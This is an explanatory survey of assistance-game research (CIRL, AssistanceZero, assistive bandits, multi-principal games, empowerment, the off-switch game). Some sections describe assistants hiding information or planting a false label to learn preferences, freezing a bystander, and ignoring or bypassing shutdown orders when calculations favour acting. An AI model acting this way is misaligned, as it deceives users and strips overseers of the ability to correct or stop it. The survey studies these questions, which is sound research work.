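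Malik and colleagues also tested what happens when the principal does not follow the optimal pair. With three ingredients and four recipes, the players made the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time if she taught the assistant, even when her choices were noisy. If she acted as though she were alone, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time when she was perfectly rational and about 40 per cent when she was not. A small pilot study found signs that people teach a robot they are working with, but Malik and colleagues describe it as very preliminary.

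Their update can handle a principal who doesn't always take her best action. The planner averages over her possible actions, weighting each by how likely she is to choose it. This works for any model in which those probabilities depend on the values of her actions, including the noisily rational model.

Another approach assumes a fixed model of how people behave and computes the assistant's best response to it. The problem then becomes a POMDP for the assistant alone, as in Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal MDP, and the assistant will be only as good as the model of the user.

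### Building houses with a trained assistant

*AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, took this approach in the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house in a space 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high. She sees the finished design as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks already in place and what she does. Both can move, place blocks and break them. Each action that brings the building closer to the design earns 1 point, and each that takes it further away loses 1.

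Here θ is the whole design. Each position can hold one of ten block types (including air), which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. The assistant can help with some tasks while knowing little about the design, such as digging out a foundation once the person has marked its outline, but it needs to know much more to add the decorations.

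Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that improves a policy by trial and error. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. An action that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 points on average, so a guess loses points on average if it is right less than half the time. Most guesses are wrong early in training, so the assistant learns to stop building before it learns to recognise what the person wants. Its reward also depends on the person's actions, which makes the effect of its own actions harder to detect.

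Rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself helped a little. With this change and an extra training signal for correct blocks, the best PPO assistant built 7 per cent of the house. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that training with this reward is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

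Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the result of every move and the score. An assistant knows neither, since the result depends partly on what the person does next and the score depends on θ. AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs:

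- how promising each of the assistant's actions looks;
- how much reward to expect from here on;
- how likely each block type is at each position in the finished house;
- what the person will probably do next.

The search tries an action, draws a likely response from the person, estimates the reward from the predicted design, and repeats this from the new situation. The network revises its prediction of the design after each imagined step, so the search can account for what the person's next actions would reveal. Because the score is a sum over blocks, the search can estimate the reward for placing a block from the probabilities for that one position, without listing 10⁴⁰⁰ houses.

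PPO had failed with this simulated person, but the trained assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158. The benefit disappeared when Laidlaw and colleagues removed the network's memory of earlier steps. This fits the corollary about belief, since an assistant with no memory cannot accumulate evidence about the goal.

### The model of the builder

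The simulated person affects how well an assistant works with real users. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person, using 18 recorded building sessions with five people. Some models simulate a person who pursues the reward almost optimally, others imitate the recordings, and a third group combines imitation with planning. The table compares one model of each kind with the real builders. A lower prediction error means the model gave a higher probability to what people did.

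| Model of the person | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal, trained with PPO | 12.2 | 99% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 2.0 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The near-optimal builder works much too fast and predicts people badly, although Laidlaw and colleagues set it up to approximate noisy rationality, the standard assumption in this field. Pure imitation predicts single actions well, but its small errors accumulate and it falls behind. Imitation with planning came closest to people overall. In tests of each assistant with all the other simulated builders, it also produced the best assistants, while the near-optimal models produced the worst.

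They then compared their method with two others that resemble common ways of training AI assistants. One assistant learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions, much as a code autocomplete tool learns from existing programs. The other received further training to imitate a human expert who had helped in half of the recorded sessions. All three assistants worked with a simulated builder that combined imitation with planning.

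| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Person's building actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Autocomplete | 2% | 240 |
| Autocomplete, then imitation of an expert | 3% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the expert-imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

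These results show that an assistance game with an enormous number of goals can produce an assistant that real people find useful. They are weaker evidence about the other training methods, because the imitator learned from only nine sessions of expert help, while AssistanceZero practised extensively against a simulator that scored it on the true design. The study also included no assistant trained on human ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a rater could hardly tell whether a step left was more helpful than a step up.

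### What an efficient method can guarantee

AssistanceZero has no guarantee about how close it gets to the best possible pair. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove one for a simpler kind of game, repeated for T rounds. In each round the principal sees her current θ and acts, the assistant responds to her action, and both see the reward.

Even here there are too many pairs of policies to check one by one. With ten possible preferences, ten signals and ten responses, the principal and the assistant each have 10¹⁰ policies, which makes 10²⁰ pairs. But the problem has a helpful structure. An assistant's policy is a set of entries such as "if she ticks tea, make tea", with at most one for each signal, and the principal picks whichever entry gives her the best result. As the set gains useful entries, a new one can add less, a property called submodularity.

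At breakfast, the entry "if she ticks coffee, make coffee" averages 0.7 as the only entry. It adds nothing once the assistant also makes coffee for a blank card and tea for a tea tick. For problems with this property, efficient algorithms can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues achieve the fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. They measure the shortfall by

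(1 − 1/e) × (total of the best fixed pair) − (total the players earned),

where the best fixed pair is the one that would have done best over all T rounds. The shortfall grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average per round shrinks towards zero, but slowly: halving this bound takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that translates sequences of her actions into policies for the assistant, the bound improves to about T^(1/2), and halving the average takes only four times as many rounds.

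They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP = NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved by a fast randomised algorithm that may sometimes miss a yes but never reports a false one. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. So having only one secret makes planning far easier than in a general Dec-POMDP, but finding the best pair can still be intractable, even when each round consists of one signal and one response.

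This limit applies to the hardest games, and many others are easy. For the same reason, the guarantee can be weak in a particular game. The best breakfast pair averages 0.95, and 63 per cent of that is 0.6. This is less than the 0.8 the players would get if the assistant always made coffee.

The guarantee also depends on what the principal does. She uses an algorithm that computes a good pair of policies from her past preferences, and she follows her half of the pair. The algorithm rarely changes the pair, so the assistant has time to learn the other half from the rewards. A real user is unlikely to follow such a procedure, so the result is easier to apply to two cooperating programs, or to a person whose software chooses the signals for her.

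### Assistants built on language models

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate responses, a model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the chatbot to produce responses that the model scores highly. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can reward deception, because raters can approve of an unhelpful answer that looks good. They also argue that scoring one response at a time discourages clarifying questions, because a question helps only later in the conversation.

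One proposal is to turn a conversation with a language model assistant into an assistance game. The messages are the actions, and θ is a written description of a task. Another language model plays a user who knows the task, and the assistant has to work out what it is. At the end, a language model that can read the task description judges whether the assistant completed the task. An assistant that failed would still get a low score if it convinced the simulated user that it had succeeded. In a programming task, θ could be a set of tests that the user cannot see, which would reward the assistant for finding bugs the user had missed.

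Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested a very similar arrangement. The simulated user and the judges are given the goal of the conversation, but the assistant receives only the messages. The researchers trained copies of one small language model in the same way, except that each copy was paired with a different simulated user. Some of these users were language models instructed to play a person, and another was a language model trained further on messages from real users.

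In a study with 283 participants, the assistant that had practised with a capable model playing a cooperative user was no better than the original, winning 51 per cent of comparisons. The one that had practised with a simulator trained on real messages won 58 per cent. Larger simulators led to better assistants only when they had learned from real messages. As in Minecraft, an assistant needs practice with something that behaves like a person. The gains were largest in open-ended work such as creative writing. For mathematics and programming, the choice of simulated user made no significant difference.

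The judge is another weak point, because an assistant that doesn't know the goal can still learn to produce what the judge rates highly. Suh and colleagues used different models for automated evaluation than for judging during training, since an assistant can overfit to the biases of its training judges. Other designs bring back more of the incentive that Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to remove. In one version of the method in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user rates the assistant at each turn, and the assistant learns to maximise the average rating. This rewards it for satisfying the user during the conversation, whether or not it completes her task.

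A commenter in the online discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda* raises two broader objections. The first is that inference becomes impractical in large, long-running environments, which AssistanceZero partly addresses. The second is that nobody has a satisfactory model of how people's preferences relate to what a machine can observe. That problem remains open, although *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids it by not inferring goals.

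Rohin Shah, who argued for assistance with the pie example, has a different doubt, about training. Deep learning is in effect a search for a program that scores well in training, and the intelligent part is the program it finds. To provide the safety benefits of an assistance game, that program would itself have to stay uncertain about what people want and learn from their behaviour. But training constrains only what the program does on the training examples, and many programs could do the same things there.

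For example, one program might ask which pie the baker wants because it is unsure, and another because it has learned to ask a question whenever a request is short. If every ambiguous request in training was short, the two score equally well. But when a long request doesn't specify the filling, only the first will ask before baking. Shah finds the framework more useful for thinking about how a deployed system should behave than for deciding how to train it. He notes that chatbots already behave much like assistants in this sense, but doubts that CIRL research contributed much to this.

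His argument also applies to AssistanceZero, even though its network has a separate output for the goal. The assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly. Its actions then came from a learned policy that no longer had to use the predicted design, and we cannot tell from good scores alone how that policy chooses actions.

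One response is to keep the belief outside the learned program. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, do this because existing methods for solving assistance games cannot handle goals and conversations in ordinary language. Their system, REVOIR, has a language model write down several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates her answer to a possible question, estimates how much better it could act with that answer, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks only if asking still comes out better than acting at once. The sous-chef makes the same calculation, but over three known pies instead of a handful of written guesses.

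On a household planning task, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's preferences without extra training. A model trained specifically in when to ask satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering task where the user could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often found that asking a question had no advantage over answering first and waiting for a correction. By contrast, ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

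Engineers can read REVOIR's guesses and check the rule that decides when to ask, so this part of the system does not depend on the results of training. But a language model still proposes the guesses, scores them, predicts the user's answers and estimates how good each outcome would be. If none of the guesses matches what the user means, REVOIR may act when it should ask. The test users were also language models, although Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made them different from REVOIR's own model of the user.

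## When the principal is unsure, sees too little or is several people

The basic CIRL game has one principal, who knows θ from the start, and a world that both players see in full. But someone trying an unfamiliar tea doesn't yet know whether she likes it, an assistant may see things she can't, and housemates who share an assistant may want different things. Researchers have extended the game to each of these cases.

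### A principal who is still learning her tastes

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a principal who finds out what she likes by trying it. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of trial and error, named after slot machines. Each arm gives a random reward with an unknown average, and the player has to divide her pulls between testing arms and using the one that looks best.

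In the assistive version, the arms could be drinks. Each morning goes as follows.

1. The principal asks for a drink, based on what she has had before and how much she enjoyed it.
2. The assistant makes that drink or a different one, based on her requests and on what it has already served.
3. She drinks it and finds out how much she likes it. The assistant does not see whether she enjoyed it.

Neither player knows θ, which is now the average reward of each drink. The person's state of mind is also hidden from the assistant, which has to work out from her requests what she has experienced. As in Fern and colleagues' model, she follows a fixed rule and is part of the environment. The measure of failure is regret, the reward lost compared with always having the best drink.

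It is easy to help someone who already knows her tastes. If she asks for her favourite option more often than any other, an assistant that always chooses what she has requested most often will have finite expected total regret, however long the game lasts.

The same assistant can fail someone who is still learning what she likes. Suppose she knows that she enjoys coffee six days in ten, and she would enjoy a new tea eight days in ten. She always asks for the drink with the better record so far. If her first cup of tea disappoints her, she asks for coffee from then on, the assistant soon serves nothing else, and neither of them discovers that the tea is better. Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant that mistakes a learner for someone who knows her tastes can keep serving the worse option forever.

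They also show that help is possible if she asks most often for the option with the best record so far. Some assistant can then bring the average regret per day down to zero in the long run. This assistant usually serves her most frequent request, but on certain days, which become rarer over time, it makes her try each option again. She tries the tea more often, its record approaches eight in ten, and her requests change.

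A strategy that does worse than others when a person acts alone can do better than them when she has an assistant. One example is win-stay-lose-shift, in which she asks for the same drink again if she enjoyed it and switches if she didn't. On her own, she keeps abandoning the tea after a bad cup, so she drinks coffee one day in three for ever. But an assistant can work out from her requests exactly which drinks she enjoyed. It can then apply the best strategy known for bandits, and Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the lowest regret anyone could achieve. The proof assumes that she either enjoys a drink or doesn't, with nothing in between, and that the assistant may override her requests. The rule is less attractive if she always gets what she asks for.

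The researchers trained assistants for several kinds of simulated learner, which chose among four options over 50 rounds. With help, a win-stay-lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner without help. The table shows how much reward an assistant added or lost.

| How the person chooses | Assistant has the right model of her | Assistant thinks she knows her tastes |
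|---|---|---|
| Best record so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Options that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The near-optimal learner lost reward even when the assistant had the right model, although the assistant could have done what she asked. Chan and colleagues attribute the loss to imperfect training.

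In another version, the assistant could either choose for the principal or let her choose. It learned to serve a variety of options at first, then to let her choose while it watched, and finally to serve what it believed was her favourite. The first phase appeared only when she was still learning.

Lawrence Chan, the first author, still thinks the paper is right that people often learn their preferences by experience, and he regards the failure of assistants that ignore this as the main result. But he now finds the advantage of informative requests fairly obvious, and worries that the setting may be too simple to be interesting. The paper has no data from real people and does not show how to build a model of human learning into a practical system. He thinks almost nobody in AI safety has built on it.

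In this version of the game, the assistant and the principal still share a reward, and communication is still valuable. The assistant must also help the principal discover what she wants, a task that the 2016 definition does not allow for.

### Hiding things from someone in order to help her

In a CIRL game, θ is the only private information. If each player can also see things that the other can't, both may gain new private information at every step, and finding the best pair of policies is as hard as in a general Dec-POMDP. An assistant with the right goal may then have a reason to withhold information from the principal.

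Emmons and colleagues define interference by comparing two actions that have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. An action interferes if it gives the principal a less informative view than the other action would. One view is less informative than another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing anything more about the world, for example by crossing out lines.

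An assistant that sees only what the principal can see never needs to interfere with her observations. Suppose the assistant installs a program on a remote computer that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The principal can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or do nothing and earn 0. Without a log, running the experiment earns −0.5 on average, so she should do nothing. If the assistant turns on logging first, she can run the experiment only when the installation worked, and the average rises to 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, which can give a model an incentive to hide error messages.

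The result changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose the principal wants to install one of five versions of a program, and only two work with her other software. The assistant knows which two but can't send her a message. It can only hide entries from the list on her screen. If it hides nothing, she picks at random and succeeds two times in five. If it hides the three versions that don't work, she always succeeds, even if she assumes the list is complete.

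Anyone who knows the assistant's rule can learn from the short list which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that if we judge whole policies this way, instead of single actions, there is always an optimal pair without interference. An assistant that can send messages doesn't need to hide entries either, because it can tell her which versions to choose. But the researchers warn that messages take time to read and that she may misunderstand them.

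An assistant may also interfere to learn about her. In a kitchen version of another of their examples, one jar holds black tea and another holds green tea, and the principal prefers one of them by 0.1. Her preference between coffee and tea is stronger, at 0.4, but the assistant doesn't know which she prefers and will have to choose between them for her on the next seven mornings. If it puts a false coffee label on one of the jars, her choice of jar shows whether she prefers coffee or tea. On average, the trick loses 0.05 today, because she no longer gets to choose between the teas, and gains 0.2 on each of the seven mornings.

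The assistant does not need such a trick if she can tell it her preference. She could also signal her preference through her choice of tea, but only if the two had agreed on a code. The example also assumes that she does not mind the trick. If she did, that would be part of her reward, and the assistant would have to count it as a loss.

A third reason to interfere is that people make mistakes. Suppose a command has two possible settings. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual tells the principal which setting is right and how much it is worth, while a short summary tells her only which is right. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, the expected rewards are

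manual: ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) + ½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) = 3.86

summary: 4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) = 3.93.

With the manual, she chooses carelessly whenever she learns that little is at stake, and gets those cases wrong 27 per cent of the time. With the summary, she always treats the choice as worth 4 and is wrong only 2 per cent of the time. The summary's advantage is small, and it depends on a model in which people take more care when they know more is at stake. Emmons and colleagues leave tests with human subjects to future work.

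They also simulated a choice among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers. The person could see the first for every product, and the assistant could see the second for some of them. The assistant could hide products from her. When it had no private information, hiding anything lowered the reward. The more it knew, the more hiding helped, up to a point, because hiding a product also wastes what she knows about it. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which made the choice for her, even though it knew less about the products than she did.

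A shared reward therefore does not guarantee that the assistant will be open with its principal. A principal who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though she is less certain than she could be, so Emmons and colleagues call the assistant's behavior interference rather than deception. Most users don't know the policy of the system they are using, so this gives them little protection.

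### Several people with different rewards

In all the games so far, the principal gains nothing by misleading the assistant about what she wants. This changes when an assistant serves several people. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) and a follow-up of the same name (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), each person has her own reward. The assistant maximises the sum of these rewards, while each person cares only about hers.

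Suppose two housemates each sweeten a cup of coffee while the assistant watches, and it then sweetens a shared pot. One likes four sugars per cup and the other likes two. If the assistant matches the average of what it sees, as maximum entropy IRL does with pooled demonstrations, the pot will have three sugars per cup. But if the first housemate puts six in her own cup, the pot will have four per cup, the amount she likes. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the best exaggeration in larger tasks too, so we can't rely on manipulation being too hard to compute.

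The general argument rests on Gibbard's theorem about group decisions. If there are more than two possible outcomes and no single person decides the outcome, any deterministic procedure will sometimes reward people for misrepresenting their preferences. A similar result covers procedures that involve chance. An assistant that learns from several people's demonstrations is a group decision procedure, so the theorem applies to it when those people care little about the demonstrations themselves.

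The woman with six sugars, however, has to drink her coffee. If she loses 1 point per cup for each sugar too many or too few, exaggerating by two sugars loses her 2 points now and gains her 1 point for every cup she later drinks from the shared pot. She benefits overall only if she expects to drink more than two such cups. Fickinger and colleagues call an arrangement collegial if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions, and prove that nobody in such an arrangement gains by misrepresenting her preferences.

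A vote shows how much this helps when people care equally about their own actions and the assistant's. Three housemates choose between coffee, tea and cocoa, and the assistant serves the winner to everyone, breaking ties at random. One housemate values coffee at 0.5, tea at 0.4 and cocoa at 0.1. One of the others has voted for tea and the other for cocoa. If she votes for coffee, the three-way tie gives her 0.33 on average. If she votes for tea, tea wins and she gets 0.4, so she does better by voting for tea even though she prefers coffee. Now suppose that each person votes by making and drinking a cup herself. Voting for coffee then gives her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 in total and voting for tea gives her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she does better by voting honestly. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that the share of possible preferences that can make dishonest voting worthwhile falls from a third to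 a ninth.

They give Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real example. Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and in 2016 pranksters took less than a day to train it to make racist comments. Sending extreme messages had no real consequences for them, unlike drinking an oversweetened coffee.

Even when people choose honestly, the assistant can't tell from a person's favourite how strongly she prefers it. Suppose two of the housemates value coffee at 0.5 and tea at 0.4, and the third values tea at 1 and nothing else. An assistant that goes by what each of them chooses would pick coffee, for a total of 1, but tea would give them 1.8. Fickinger and colleagues propose a method in which the assistant grants a person's request only if she hasn't made it before, so that over time she reveals her whole ranking. They prove that the best possible total is larger than this method's total by at most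 a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

These results come from proofs and small simulations, without human participants. They also assume that the assistant should maximise the sum of everyone's rewards, which is a moral choice that the model can't justify.

### Increasing her control instead of inferring her goal

Some researchers avoid inferring θ altogether. At breakfast, an assistant could put both coffee and tea within the principal's reach and leave the choice to her. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, build assistants on this idea by using empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens:

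E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s).

A is a sequence of T actions, S_T is the state that follows it, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about that state from the actions. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. If chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach. In one of their examples, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person, and two lead to the same place. Opening all four gives her no more control than opening two usable doors that lead to different places.

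Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference in a simulated grid where the assistant can move heavy blocks that trap a person. The results below are for when the person started in the middle of the grid.

| What the assistant uses | She reaches her goal | Average steps when she succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Two possible goals, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Two possible goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
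| Every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Empowerment, with no goals | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference is clearly better than empowerment when the assistant has a short list of possible goals that contains the right one. It fails when the assistant puts a block on top of the true goal. The principal then waits beside the block, which gives the assistant no further evidence, so nothing changes. An empowerment-based assistant would move the block because the block restricts her.

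In a study with 20 people, Du and colleagues tested a copilot for a game in which players land a spacecraft at a site the copilot can't see. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot received a bonus for keeping the craft controllable, compared with 17 per cent without the bonus. The bonus only roughly approximated empowerment, using how widely ten random continuations of the flight spread out.

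Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version that works in larger tasks. They measure how much the person's current action affects later states, given how she really behaves, and add this up over time. They also prove a link between this quantity, 𝓔, and her reward:

√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) · J,

where J is her expected reward averaged over all the goals she might have. High empowerment therefore guarantees some minimum average reward. The proof assumes that she is noisily rational, that she can reach every state, that the assistant looks far enough ahead and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states. An average over so many goals says little about whether she will achieve the one she has.

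In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, the new assistant and a simulated partner scored 91, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred rewards. But an assistant that moved at random scored 69, so the comparison mainly shows that this form of reward inference worked badly. In the other two layouts, the new assistant beat both reward inference and random movement, which did about equally well.

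*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the idea to code completion. The assistant learns to write only the code that a language model can easily predict and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent preferred the trained assistant to an untrained model whose suggestions were about twice as long. The trained assistant made far fewer suggestions, and the programmers accepted 8.1 per cent of them, compared with 6.2 per cent of the untrained model's. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, which differ a good deal from everyday software work.

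Empowerment can also conflict with what people want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of holiday. An assistant whose only objective was to increase the family's options would have a reason to discourage the decision. Myers and colleagues also point out that a designer could reverse the objective to reduce an opponent's power.

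More power for one person can mean less for someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to grids where an assistant moves boxes for a user. They counted how often the bystander had less control over events than it did with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | It maximises the user's empowerment | It infers the user's goal |
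|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only when the assistant could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment-based assistant assumed random movements when calculating what the user could do, so it had less reason to stop them.

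A further test gave the user's and the bystander's empowerment equal weight. Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant had reduced the bystander's control, the new objective increased it in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. An assistance game could take the bystander into account if the user cared about him, since θ would then include that concern. But in these experiments, the goal-inferring assistant considered only which square the user wanted to reach.

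## Whether the assistant accepts correction

An assistant that can freeze a bystander could also keep its own principal away from the off switch. Doing so would usually help a machine achieve a fixed goal, even if nobody designed it to preserve itself. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off.

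The assistant in a CIRL game has a reason to accept correction, because the principal knows more about their shared reward than it does. If she tries to switch it off, it was probably about to do something she doesn't want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this argument as a small game.

### Act, stop or ask

The assistant is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the principal, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the principal its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the assistant off.

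Suppose the assistant is tidying the kitchen and considers throwing out a shelf of old cookbooks. Throwing them out is worth 10 to its principal if she wants the space and −10 if she is attached to the books. The assistant thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she wants the space.

| Option | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Throw the books out | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Tell her and wait, if she never makes mistakes | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

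Waiting is better because she saves the books in the four cases out of ten in which she wants them.

More generally, let U be the value of the action to her and π(U) the probability that she allows it. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if she allows an action exactly when it is good for her, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad. The sous-chef had the same reason to ask about the pie, although asking reduced the reward in that example and does not here.

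The proof requires her decision to depend on what she wants. If lightning switched the assistant off half the time, waiting would earn 1, less than acting at once. Earlier work by Soares and colleagues had tried to modify a fixed goal so that a machine would accept being switched off. At best, this made the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

### A person who makes mistakes

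Now suppose that the principal gives the wrong answer with probability e. Waiting then earns

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

If she is wrong one time in ten, the expected value of asking is 5, and the assistant should still ask. At an error rate of e = 0.4 it is 2, the same as acting at once, and above that the assistant does better by acting without asking. The assistant would also be wrong with probability 0.4 if it threw the books out without asking, so in this example an assistant that favours acting should ask only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

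The same threshold determines whether the assistant obeys an order to stop. With e at 0.1, an order to stop lowers the probability that she wants the space from 0.6 to 0.14, so the assistant leaves the books alone. If the probability had started at 0.99 and e were 0.02, the order would lower it only to 0.67, and the assistant would still expect to please her by throwing the books out.

Sometimes an assistant is right not to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

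A noisily rational person makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake, which makes her a better judge than someone with a constant error rate. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate exactly when an assistant should defer to her. If its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives when

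|μ| ≤ βσ²/2,

where β is her rationality. With β at 1 and σ at 4, the assistant waits unless the expected value is above 8 or below −8. If it learns enough to halve σ, the limits shrink to 2 and −2.

The assistant may also misunderstand a person who makes no mistakes. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob considers booking Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first 40.5. If Rob mishears a fraction e of her answers, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so it is worse than booking at once if he mishears more than about 1.2 per cent of them.

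Neth adds that some reasonable designs would not always value free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. An agent that is not certain to update its beliefs correctly may do the same, and exact updating is intractable in large problems.

Designers could try to keep the assistant asking its principal by making it less certain about what she wants than its evidence warrants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the assistant less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, because an assistant with no idea what she wants does not know which actions to propose.

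### What only the assistant knows

In the off-switch game the principal knows everything she needs to judge the plan. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has written is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

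| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking her, even when she is perfectly rational and they share a reward. Private information, which gave an assistant a reason to hide things from her in the earlier examples, here gives it a reason not to ask.

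The assistant in this example cannot tell her what kind of code it has written. If it could, she would allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and it could always ask. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking can be optimal if the assistant can tell her everything it sees, or if it knows nothing useful that she doesn't.

Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer to her less, the opposite of what a designer would expect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always asks if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, it runs one of the two kinds of code without asking. The average reward rises from 1 to 1.33, but she gets fewer chances to stop the assistant. More communication can also reduce deference if the channel is too narrow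 to carry everything the assistant knows.

These policies benefit the principal by definition, since they earn the highest reward. Garber and colleagues still see reason for concern, because the reward in the model may leave out part of what she wants.

### More rounds and the price of asking

The off-switch game ends after one action. In a longer game, switching off also means giving up every later chance to help. Suppose there are 100 rounds and the principal can answer a proposal only with "yes" or "switch off". She answers the assistant's first proposal with "switch off", but it has another idea, which is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 per round. If it stays on and proposes this idea, she will say "yes" only if it is worth 1, so the expected reward over the remaining 99 rounds is half of 99, or 49.5. Switching off gives 0, so the assistant should ignore the order.

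A third possible answer, "not that, but stay on", solves this problem. A rational principal would give this answer whenever she thought the assistant might still be useful, so an order to switch off would mean she expected nothing good from the assistant.

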